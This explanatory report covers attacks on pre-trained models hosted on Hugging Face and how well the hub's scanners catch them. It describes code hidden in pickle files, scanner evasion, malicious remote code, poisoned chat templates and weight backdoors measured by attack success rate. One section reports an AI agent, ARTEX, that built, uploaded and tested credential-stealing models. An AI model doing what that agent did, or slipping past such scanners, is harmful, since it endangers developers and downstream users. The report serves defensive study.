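# Whether model hubs' defences can catch hidden attacks on pre-trained models before they reach downstream models

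## What a model hub is and what it checks

A model hub is a website that stores machine-learning models and lets people download them. Most of the models are pre-trained, meaning someone has already trained them on large, general data for others to use or adapt. The largest hub is Hugging Face, which belongs to a New York company of the same name. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026, up from nearly 1.9 million in August 2025, according to JikGuard's *Cisco’s Foundation AI Advances AI Supply Chain Security With Hugging Face* (2025). Nusca (2026), in *It's official*, put the site's users at 18 million people and 200,000 businesses. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.9 billion, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027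 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported in December that the sale was still pending.

Most developers who need a large model download one from a hub and adapt it for their product instead of building their own from scratch. A hidden modification in one popular upload can therefore end up in many products whose makers have never had contact with the attacker. Hugging Face and several security companies scan uploads for these modifications, but how much the scans can catch depends a good deal on where in the upload the modification is.

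### Pre-trained models and fine-tuning

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A large language model has billions of them. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Training the biggest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which most companies and nearly all universities cannot afford.

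Fine-tuning continues the same training procedure from the finished weights, using a much smaller set of data for a particular task. A hospital that wants a model to sort incoming letters by department can start with one already trained on English, so a few thousand sorted letters and some hours on one machine may be enough. A variant that needs less computation leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small additional set, called an adapter or LoRA, which people can share as a separate file.

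The hospital's version is a downstream model. The term covers any model made from another, whether by fine-tuning it, compressing it, merging it with a different model or training a new one to imitate its outputs. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so it takes little compute and the downstream model keeps most of what the original contained, including things the original's author did not mention. Reading the model file does little to reveal them, because it is just a very long list of numbers.

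### What a repository contains

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder that records every change as a commit. Besides the weights, a typical repository has a configuration file, which describes the model's structure (how many layers, how wide), and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. Models made for conversation also have a chat template, a small script that the software running the model uses before every reply to turn the conversation into the exact text the model reads.

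Some repositories also include Python code, usually because standard software does not support the model's unusual structure. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, prompts the user for consent before running such code. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a flaw in some versions of the library, which saved one such file to the user's disk before prompting for consent, though they did not run it.

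Weights come in several file formats, some safer than others. Pickle is a general Python format and the default for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, those instructions can import and call a function, so opening the file can run code. Hugging Face developed safetensors as the alternative. A safetensors file can hold only weights and a description of them. The loader rejects a file unless its declared contents fill it exactly, so nobody can append extra data. Hugging Face had the security firm Trail of Bits audit safetensors.

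GGUF, the usual format for running a model on one's own computer, packs settings, chat template and weights into a single file. Düzgün notes that programs that load GGUF read only the parts of the file listed in its header, so they skip any data after the last weights without a warning. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 repositories, about 7% of the total, have GGUF files.

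### From an upload to a product

Suppose a university group trains a language model and uploads it. A volunteer converts it to GGUF, compresses it to fit on a laptop, and uploads the result under another name. A small software company downloads the original, fine-tunes it on customers' questions and uses it for its help desk. Someone could alter the model at nearly every step.

The group might be dishonest, or might have trained on data that an outsider had tampered with. An attacker could also take over an honest group's account. Developers often leave passwords and access tokens in files they publish. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working credentials in the hub's public datasets, including tokens with permission to push changes. Attackers could target the hub's own servers too. An intruder got into Hugging Face's systems in July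 2026, and the company reconstructed the incident in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

The volunteer's converted copy is a separate risk because it comes from a different person. Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, showed that an attacker can change the chat template inside a legitimate GGUF file and re-upload it. Other attackers imitate the name of a real release instead. In May 2026, a repository posing as an OpenAI release copied the real description almost word for word and spread password-stealing software for Windows. It was among the hub's top trending repositories and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

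An owner can also change a repository after people have begun to trust it, and a developer who downloads by name normally gets the latest version. Düzgün found two models, uploaded on 22 and 24 November 2026, whose owner rewrote their chat templates on the 26th. Signed commits can tie each change to its author's key, but Hugging Face points out that a signature only shows where a file came from, not whether it is safe.

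### What Hugging Face checks

The oldest check is an ordinary virus scan. Hugging Face runs it on every file at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that compares files with signatures of known malware. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, began scanning all public files with an updated version of the engine in August 2025, according to GIXtools' *Cisco teams with Hugging Face for AI model anti-malware*. Cisco has since added recognition of AI model files to ClamAV 1.5. The virus scan did not originally cover attacks through pickle.

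Hugging Face has a second scanner for pickle files. It reads a file's instructions without running them, lists the functions the file would import, and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face displays this list beside the file. It maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and says the method is "not 100% foolproof".

A third check, for secrets, mainly protects the uploader. At each push, a program called TruffleHog searches the files for passwords and keys left in by mistake. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the owner gets an email only if the program has confirmed that the secret works. Users who download the model learn nothing from this check, but it makes it harder for an outsider to take over the uploader's account.

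Three outside companies add their own results:

- Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, examines the files of public repositories for attacks through pickle, through Keras (another machine-learning library with a format that can contain code) and through other routes, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the company describes. By 1 April 2025 it had covered 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and raised 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025).
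- JFrog's scanner starts from the observation that code inside a model file is often harmless. When it finds code it analyses what the code would do, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. JFrog claims that this removes 96% of the false alarms that other scanners on the hub raise, which is the company's own figure for its own product.
- VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus engines, joined on 23 October 2025. Its verdict appears beside a file before the user downloads it, VirusTotal (2025) announced, with a link to a full public report. HiddenLayer later observed that Hugging Face had sent it the complete files of the repositories HiddenLayer was studying, and that VirusTotal's subscribers could still retrieve them.

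The scanners do not always agree. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns customers that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's scanner does not, and vice versa. When one scanner flags a model and several others pass it, the developer has to decide which result to trust.

### What happens after an unsafe result

If a scanner rates even one file in a repository unsafe, the site warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. Once the file is removed, the repository appears as safe again. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) also describes a notice on the repository and does not mention blocking downloads. An older article, *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, said the site flagged problems but in most cases did not remove the model, leaving users to download it at their own risk.

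A warning on a model's web page helps only people who look at the page, and developers commonly download models with a line of code. In a review written before its own scanner joined the hub, Protect AI found that a program could download and load a flagged model without any warning, and that the site's warning banners appeared inconsistently. The hub has since redesigned how it displays results, so the finding about banners may be out of date. Companies can separately buy tools that block risky downloads. JFrog sells a proxy between a firm's developers and the hub that blocks models it rates as high-risk, and Cisco sells a similar product.

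A missing badge does not mean that a scan found the file clean. The scanner may still be working on the file or may not have reached it yet, which can take a few minutes, or the scan may have failed.

Hugging Face takes malicious repositories offline, but sometimes only after many downloads. By 29 November 2026, two days after Düzgün's report came out, it had disabled all five malicious repositories named in the report, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Users had already downloaded them 2,428 times by then, and disabling a repository does not affect the copies on their machines.

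PyTorch Hub, a catalogue run by the PyTorch project, instead lists a model only after a maintainer has accepted the author's proposed entry, so a person sees the loading code before the public does. The catalogue has a few dozen entries. Cisco's 2025 estimate for Hugging Face was one new model every seven seconds, or more than 12,000 a day, which is too many for any staff of reviewers to read.

### Three places a modification can sit

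The most familiar place to hide an attack is in code that runs when a model is loaded, either inside a pickle file or in a repository's Python files. It harms whoever loads the model, and the model does not have to work. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an account, found by JFrog in November 2026, that published a repository with code for stealing credentials and no weights. The hub showed no warning for the repository, but Hugging Face disabled it the same day. Most of the hub's checks are aimed at this kind of code. The code does not normally pass into a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning produces a new weights file, but it may already have given the attacker control of the developer's computer.

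An attack can also hide in the settings around the weights, above all in the chat template. A malicious template can add instructions to a conversation that the user never sees. It does this with ordinary template functions, so a signature scan may find nothing to match. Developers who fine-tune a model usually keep its template, so they would pass the added instructions on. Once someone notices the problem, they can fix it simply by replacing the template, without changing the weights.

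The third place is the weights. Here the modification is usually a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. This condition, called the trigger, may be an odd phrase in the input or a circumstance such as a user compressing the model. VirusTotal's announcement lists hidden backdoors among the dangers of shared models, but the tools it lists for model files search for risky code and unsafe ways of opening a file, and a backdoor in the weights involves neither. A safetensors file can hold such a backdoor as easily as a pickle file can. Tools that search weights for backdoors exist, but the hub does not list them among its checks.

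Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For example, someone might alter a model that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative so that it labels any review containing a certain phrase as positive. On 1,000 ordinary reviews, the altered model gets 930 right, the same number as the original. A tester then adds the phrase to 200 negative reviews, and the model labels 190 of them positive, so the ASR is 190 divided by 200, or 95%. At the model's normal error rate of 7%, it would have mislabelled about 14 of the 200 without the phrase, so the phrase accounts for about 176 of the 190.

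The tester in this example knew the phrase, but a developer who does not know it can measure only the first number, 93%, and will find the model as good as any other. Testing on more ordinary reviews will not change that unless one of them happens to contain the phrase.

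## The 2022 study that found hub defences insufficient

*An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2022) concluded that model hubs' defences were insufficient, because the best attacks of the time could go undetected and affect downstream models. The eight researchers, from Purdue University, Loyola University Chicago and the University of Illinois, presented it that November and believed it was the first security study of model hubs. Like earlier researchers studying npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, they examined who can publish models, who can change existing ones, and what protections exist against abuse.

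### Eight hubs, one of them open

The researchers searched Google for "machine learning model hub" and "deep learning model hub" and kept the eight sites that hosted models and had accessible documentation. They sorted these hubs by who may contribute. An open hub accepts uploads from anyone without review. At a gated hub, staff check each submission against the hub's criteria. A commercial hub publishes only what its own staff submit.

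| Hub | Type | Models in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Open | 60,904 |
| TensorFlow Hub | Gated | 1,273 |
| Model Zoo | Gated | 1,211 |
| NVIDIA NGC | Commercial | 450 |
| MATLAB Model Hub | Commercial | 60 |
| PyTorch Hub | Gated | 48 |
| ONNX Model Zoo | Gated | 11 |
| Modelhub | Gated | 6 |

Hugging Face was the only open hub and held 60,904 models, 95% of those in the table. In late November 2026, it had about 54 times as many.

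Jiang and colleagues could not study the protections at gated and commercial hubs because those hubs restrict access, so their finding that hub defences are insufficient applies only to Hugging Face. They reasoned that having a small, trusted set of contributors makes a malicious change less likely but reduces variety, as with Apple's app store compared with Android's.

The 2022 study found four defences on Hugging Face. An organisation can give its members different roles, although anyone with the writer role can change every repository the organisation owns. It can also earn a verified badge by showing that it controls a particular web domain. Contributors can sign their commits, and users can then download exactly the signed version. The fourth defence was an automatic scan with ClamAV.

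The badge and the signatures were optional, and few used them. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), the team's follow-up, used an August 2022 copy of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories. Only 132 repositories (0.21%) had signed commits, and 199 of 6,243 organisations (about 3%) had a verified badge. ClamAV flagged none of the models, but this doesn't show whether they were free of malware or contained malware that ClamAV could not recognise.

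### Why a wrong model card helps an attacker

The 2022 study's main experiment checked model cards, the descriptions that uploaders write for their models. A card may state the model's accuracy on a standard test. The researchers looked for such claims in the machine-readable part of the cards for 239 Hugging Face models, then ran the models on test data and compared the results with the claims.

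Only 8 of the 53 object-detection models and 4 of the 26 image-classification models made a claim that the researchers could check, compared with 136 of the 160 sentiment-analysis models, which judge the mood of a text. Some models missed their stated accuracy by more than 5%, including some from large companies such as Meta. The researchers do not say how many did.

The researchers tested too few image models to show how common the problem was. All eight object-detection models came from two publishers, Facebook and a group called hustvl, according to the study's published data, PurdueDualityLab's *SCORED22-PTMSupplyChain*. The researchers tested more sentiment models, but on only one dataset.

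A model card can be wrong without any attack. Nine of the 12 practitioners interviewed for the follow-up complained that models performed differently from what their authors claimed, and they suggested mundane causes such as missing training settings and broken scripts. Jiang and colleagues worried that wrong cards make tampering harder to notice. Suppose a card lists 93% accuracy and an attacker swaps in weights that reach 89%. A developer who measured 89% would have a reason to investigate if cards were normally right. If cards are often wrong, the developer will probably blame the card or their own set-up and carry on. When a card states no accuracy, the developer has no figure to compare with.

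Better model cards, however, would catch only tampering that noticeably lowers a model's performance. In *BadNets*, one of the attack papers that the 2022 study relies on, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a backdoor in a model that recognises American traffic signs. A yellow square on a stop sign made the model read it as a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. On ordinary images, the altered model's average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an unaltered one. A developer would probably not worry about a difference of 0.7 points, even with a perfectly accurate card. Jiang and colleagues note that some attacks leave a model's performance unchanged.

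### Insiders and outsiders

The study describes two kinds of attacker. One is an insider, which on an open hub means a rogue employee or anyone else with access to the hub's servers. An insider could alter stored weights directly. Jiang and colleagues thought this would be easy to do undetected, because many open hubs did not properly check that the file a user downloads is the one the author uploaded.

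Users may not check either. In 2017 Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, an early collection of 39 models, and found one whose file did not match its published checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. The model's author had probably forgotten to update the checksum. None of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch.

An outsider has only an ordinary user's rights, but on an open hub those include publishing models, so an outsider can upload a tampered model or imitate the name of a well-known one. At gated and commercial hubs, the people who maintain the models count as insiders, and an outsider can do little more than download a model and try to reconstruct it or its training data.

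By this definition, the intruder who got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was an insider, despite having no connection with the company. The authors do not apply the definition consistently, since they later call a misbehaving maintainer an insider too, without limiting this to gated hubs. Access to the servers is the more useful dividing line for judging defences. An outsider has to upload a file, which gives the hub a chance to scan it, but someone who can change files on the server may not need to upload anything.

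An outsider can also take over a trusted maintainer's account. To estimate the potential damage, Jiang and colleagues used the commit histories of all models on Hugging Face to work out how many repositories each maintainer had access to. A small number of the roughly 8,000 maintainers had access to a disproportionate share of the repositories. An attacker who took over one of those accounts could influence "hundreds of models", though the paper doesn't give a more precise figure.

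Counting commits probably understates the reach of some accounts, because someone with write access in a large organisation can change repositories they have never committed to. On the other hand, the authors suggested that reach might be spread more evenly on model hubs than on npm, since models cost more to make than packages. They left this for future research to measure.

### The argument about ClamAV

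Jiang and colleagues correctly argued that ClamAV, which was built for ordinary software, could not detect attacks specific to models. This part of the argument hardly needs an experiment, because Hugging Face acknowledged that ClamAV missed attacks through pickle, and a backdoor in the weights has no malware signature for ClamAV to match.

Attackers can also hide ordinary malware inside a model's weights. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) submitted models altered this way to VirusTotal, and none of 58 antivirus engines flagged them. The researchers acknowledge, however, that fine-tuning can break the hidden data.

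The study's only evidence from an actual hub was a single upload, which it cites twice. Yannic Kilcher, a researcher and YouTuber, had published *totally-harmless-model* under the account ykilcher to show that loading a model from Hugging Face could run code. The hub gave no warning. The security company Checkmarx tried the model and found that it opened a browser in the background.

Jiang and colleagues took this as proof that people could upload an EvilModel, which hides malware in a model's weights, to Hugging Face. But Kilcher had put his code in the instructions of a pickle file, not in the weights. His upload showed that the hub was failing to catch malicious code in 2022, but it didn't test whether the hub could find a backdoor.

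That gap has since narrowed. By February 2025, Hugging Face was marking the weights file in Kilcher's repository as unsafe and listing the suspicious function it imports. Cisco, which helped fund the 2022 study, later adapted ClamAV to model files.

### What the evidence supported in 2022

The authors did not test a hub's defences by planting backdoors or uploading a malicious file. Trail of Bits did upload one for *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), and Hugging Face's scanners missed it. The 2022 authors relied on earlier laboratory work, including a 2020 paper on poisoned weights in language models, for the claim that attacks affect downstream models.

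*BadNets* has the clearest numbers among the papers they cite. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads the backdoored American model and retrains part of it on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained model got 74.9% of ordinary Swedish images right, slightly more than a model without the backdoor retrained in the same way (72.7%). With the trigger in the picture, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the model without the backdoor. So the backdoor survived, but in a much weaker form. Gu and colleagues could strengthen it enough to reduce accuracy on triggered images to 45.1%, but accuracy on ordinary images then dropped to 68.3%, which a careful user might notice.

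None of these attacks demonstrates the whole of the 2022 conclusion:

- Kilcher's upload got past the hub's checks, but its code would not normally pass into a fine-tuned model.
- The models in *EvilModel* got past the antivirus engines, but fine-tuning can destroy what they hide.
- The backdoor in *BadNets* partly survived retraining, but its authors did not put it through a hub's scanners.

A virus scanner has nothing to find in a model like the one in *BadNets*. Taken together, the evidence available in 2022 suggested that a competent attacker could probably have published a backdoored model on Hugging Face without being detected, and that some of the backdoor could have survived in models built on it. The evidence did not show how often the defences failed or whether anyone was exploiting them. The 2022 study said that abuse of pre-trained models "appears to be relatively rare" compared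 with abuse of ordinary software, but predicted that it would increase soon.

### Detection and spread

The study's conclusion combines two independent claims, so for each attack we need to know both whether the hub's defences detected the modification and whether it affected downstream models.

A hub's defences detect an attack only if they flag the modification before people rely on the model. If a researcher finds it by hand months later, that does not show that the defences work. To count as reaching a downstream model, the attack's harmful behaviour must still be present after any fine-tuning or compression that the downstream model's maker applied to the altered original.

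Detection does not necessarily stop people from using a model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of these (22.1%) named in the code of at least one open-source project. The flagged models appeared in more than 5,000 code repositories and over 1,200 applications hosted on Hugging Face, and 419 other models were fine-tuned versions of them.

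A flag means that a scanner found something unsafe, which is not always a deliberate attack. A model's name in a piece of code does not prove that anyone runs it. The 419 may be too low because the researchers relied on tags in each model's description that name the model it came from.

One of the flagged models is a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI's database lists it as able to run code through pickle, yet 449 code repositories refer to it. Nguyen and colleagues found 24 models fine-tuned from it, only some of which kept the unsafe file format.

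## Malicious code in model files

Hugging Face's scanners catch malicious pickle files, but researchers keep finding ones they missed. The scanners concentrate on pickle files, such as the flagged sentiment classifier, so they should do better against this attack than against any other. By late 2026, attackers were also putting their code in repositories' Python files, which the scanners classified even less accurately.

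### How opening a file runs code

When someone opens a pickle file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out the file's instructions in order. Most of them do simple things, like creating a number or adding it to a list. For more complex objects, the programmer who designs the type can name a function that rebuilds them. For a model's weights, this might be a function that reads numbers from a file. The pickle file stores the function's name and inputs, and when someone opens the file, Python looks up the function and calls it.

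Python does not check that the function is related to the object, so an attacker can write a file that names a function for running operating-system commands. Python will call it while the model is loading, before the user has anything to inspect. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011.

Pickle remains popular because it can store almost any Python object. Kellas and colleagues counted the formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In their latest count, from March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file. About 21% of the models were available only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Repositories with pickle files were downloaded 2.1 billion times a month, and the number was rising. However, 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories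 that also offered safetensors, so many users may have loaded the safe version.

### What a list of functions misses

Hugging Face's pickle scanner, picklescan, and Protect AI's open-source scanner ModelScan check the functions a file would import against a list, mostly of functions known to be dangerous.

A list of forbidden functions covers only those its makers thought of. Python and the popular machine-learning libraries contain many thousands of functions, and one that looks harmless can call a dangerous one. Forbidding more functions leads to more false alarms. For example, the hub's scanner highlights suspicious imports in a model from the flair library that picks out names in English text and has more than a million downloads. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to review its operations and then the library's source code, which few users would do.

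Even a complete list would not be enough, because a scanner also has to read a file the same way as the software that loads it. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that picklescan had not flagged. The technique, which ReversingLabs called nullifAI, used unusual packaging that picklescan did not process properly. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of hearing about them, and ReversingLabs thought they were more likely a test of the method than a real campaign. In December 2025, JFrog disclosed three flaws in picklescan that the program's maintainer had fixed three months earlier. Each could have let a malicious file pass as clean.

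Some scanners analyse what the code would do instead of only checking names. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents one called MalHug, which extracts the code from a model file, traces how data moves between functions, and compares the result with patterns of malicious behaviour. This helps because many attacks combine steps that are ordinary on their own. Many harmless programs read files or open network connections, but a model that reads saved passwords and sends them to an unknown server is almost certainly malicious.

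The researchers ran MalHug for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, and found 91 malicious models and nine datasets with malicious loading scripts. Some stole passwords from browsers, and others opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. About one model in 7,700 was found to be malicious, but the true rate could be higher because MalHug may have missed some. More recently, JFrog identified 495 malicious models on Hugging Face for its 2026 supply-chain report, according to CIO Influence. JFrog used its own methods, so the two counts cannot be used to measure how fast the problem is growing.

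Crude attacks still got through in 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that posed as a version of Qwen2, an Alibaba language model. It contained no real weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell. By 30 March it had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the hub either showed "No issue" or still had the file in its queue. A scanner that hasn't checked the file yet hasn't misjudged it, but it also can't protect anyone who downloads the file before the scan.

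### Permitting only what a model needs

Researchers are more likely to write up a malicious file that scanners missed than one they caught, so individual cases are not enough to estimate how often scanners fail. Kellas and colleagues measured the failure rate on 84 malicious and 252 clean models. ModelScan missed nine of the malicious models, five of them because the functions they used were not on its list of unsafe functions. ModelTracer, a research tool that loads a file and records what happens, missed 40. It looked for only a few kinds of activity, which did not include reading or changing files.

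The researchers also tested two restricted loaders, which allow only functions on a permitted list and so can block new attacks. PyTorch has one, the weights-only unpickler, and has used it by default since version 2.6. Its list is short and mostly covers PyTorch's own functions, so it also rejects many harmless models. Of 1,426 popular repositories that had models only in pickle format, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the loader would reject. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The maintainers of flair turned the restriction off in their library so that its models would load, which leaves their users dependent on scanners again.

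PickleBall, the researchers' own loader, makes a separate list for each library. It works in two stages:

1. Before anyone loads a model, PickleBall analyses the library's source code, starting from the definition of the type of model the user expects. It works out which objects such a model can contain, which objects those can contain in turn, and which functions Python needs to rebuild them all. Making the list takes about 14 seconds for a typical library.
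2. When the user loads a model, PickleBall allows only the functions on that library's list. If the file asks for any other, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. An honest model can therefore still work when the missing function concerns only a leftover record of its training.

| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Clean models flagged or refused (of 252) |
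|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that runs the file | 40 | 0 |
| Weights-only unpickler | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 | 51 |

PickleBall blocked all the malicious models and loaded 201 of the clean ones (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for PyTorch's loader. Of the 51 clean models it failed to load, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models whose files do not name functions consistently. For most of the other libraries, it loaded every clean model.

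PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models deserves some caution, because all but two of the 84 were files that scanners had already found on Hugging Face, and their makers had no reason to try to defeat PickleBall. An attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions, although the researchers knew of no such attack. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. PickleBall runs on the user's computer, so it protects only the people who install it.

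### What safetensors leaves open

A safetensors file cannot be used for this attack because it contains no instructions. Zhao and colleagues compared 15 model formats and judged that five, all related to pickle, could run an attacker's code when loaded. Four formats for TensorFlow and Keras could do so in some circumstances, and the other six, including safetensors and GGUF, could not. Düzgün found that attackers have since hidden Windows malware in GGUF files, but loading such a file does not start the malware.

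A safe format for the weights does not protect users from a repository's Python code, which runs only if the user allows it through a setting called trust_remote_code. The code can then do anything the user's own programs can. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). Uploaders created fewer than a hundred such repositories a month in late 2022, but 4,898 in April 2025. The researchers also read about 600 online discussions of the setting and its equivalent on PyTorch Hub, and found that many developers wrongly thought the setting only let the software read a description of the model.

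Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners, including ClamAV, picklescan and ModelScan, on the repositories they had collected, and none flagged anything in the code that would run when a model was loaded. The study did not establish that this code contained malware, so the result does not show that the scanners missed any. But these tools mainly examine model files, and none of the five hubs in the study fully isolated a model's custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

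Extending the scans to Python code would not be simple. The researchers searched for thousands of known malware signatures and found matches in 2,562 of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches were with a signature for a 3D graphics format. Legitimate model code also does things that malware does. Another tool found 3,803 places where a model's code downloaded further files from Hugging Face without proper precautions, so a scanner that treated every such download as an attack would raise far too many alarms.

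The security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from a campaign that began in September 2026, Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted servers with powerful graphics chips. The most popular one contained no model. Its Python code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and some versions also opened a reverse shell.

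By 28 October that repository had 28,412 downloads. Scanners from Protect AI and JFrog had checked it for known malware and dangerous file formats, but did not identify what its Python code did. Hugging Face deleted the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The download count probably overstates the harm. Pluto Security warned that downloads do not equal infected servers, and estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000.

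Malicious Python files can also work without the trust setting. According to HiddenLayer, the password-stealing software in the fake OpenAI release of May 2026 came from a Python file that people could start by running the repository's scripts themselves.

### The AI agent's two models

In November 2026, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested a set of malicious models. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent. The company published its report, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, on 24 November, the day of the attack, and ThreatRoundup summarises it.

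The agent disguised the first model as a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, a Meta language model. The agent put code for stealing passwords and access keys in the repository's Python files and in two pickle files, and added an attack through the chat template. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The code sent the agent's own API key and database password to a repository on Hugging Face, where JFrog found them.

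Up-to-date software would have stopped part of this attack. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the two pickle files by default, and Transformers renders chat templates in a way that blocks the third route. The Python files would still have run for anyone who had enabled trust_remote_code.

Five hours later, the same account published its second model, the repository without weights that drew no warning from the hub. This model relied on Python files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Between the two models, the account had uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how software would load them. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that any real victim's data had been sent back. The quick removal probably limited the harm, but an agent that can upload, test and revise a model within hours can easily search for attacks that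 scanners miss.

### Bugs in the software that loads models

The trust setting protects users only if the loading software enforces it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described several flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that could let a malicious repository run code on a user's machine without the user's permission. Users install Diffusers about 200,000 times a day.

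Mascellino (2026) explains in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the flaws had a common cause. Diffusers checked a repository for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, so the check could miss code that the library later ran. Hugging Face moved the check to the loading step in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026. Anyone who kept the library up to date was therefore already protected from these flaws when Zaban and Shani's employer, Zafran Security, published the findings on 27 July. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers.

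In June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported another flaw that let malicious models run code. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Diffusers CogView4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in how Diffusers read saved models, which also let an attacker run code if a user opened a malicious file. Safetensors cannot prevent such attacks because the flaws are in the software around the weights.

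### How the code can reach later models

Malicious loading code does not normally carry over into a fine-tuned model, although code that keeps running on the developer's machine could copy the training data. The code reaches other users if someone copies the file that contains it. Antipov reported that when Hugging Face blocked the most popular cryptocurrency miner, a copy under another account was still available. Fine-tuned models with an unusual structure are more exposed because they need the same Python code as the original. Their publishers either copy that code or refer to it in the original repository. If they refer to it without specifying a fixed version, any later change by the original's owner can also affect the fine-tuned models. Siddiq and colleagues warn that a major release can prompt thousands of derived models, each of which may pass on unsafe code.

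Fine-tuning can also bring pickle back into model families that had stopped using it. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 released them as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of all three whose publishers had added a pickle file containing the training settings. The researchers did not report that any of these files was malicious, but each is a natural place for an attacker who takes over the repository to hide code.

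An attacker who has broken into a developer's machine could also alter the weights of the models there. Code in the AI agent's second model searched for stored credentials and for the folders where servers keep their models. Finding these would help an attacker alter weights, although JFrog described the aim as stealing credentials. None of the attackers in these cases is known to have changed a victim's weights. If one did, the developer might unknowingly publish the altered model under a trusted name.

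## The November 2026 models with poisoned chat templates

In November 2026, two accounts on Hugging Face attacked users through their models' chat templates. Düzgün, who publishes security research under the name Malspark, scanned every public model repository on the hub on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models. By the next day, the models had 2,428 downloads in total. Mir2k had published two of them, with 1,946 downloads, and timdedid had published the other three, with 482.

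The scan read the header and the end of each GGUF file over the network and analysed the text of 572,184 templates, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026). It did not run any models or download the 2.56 petabytes of weights. Düzgün then checked the suspicious results by hand and excluded security tests and research samples.

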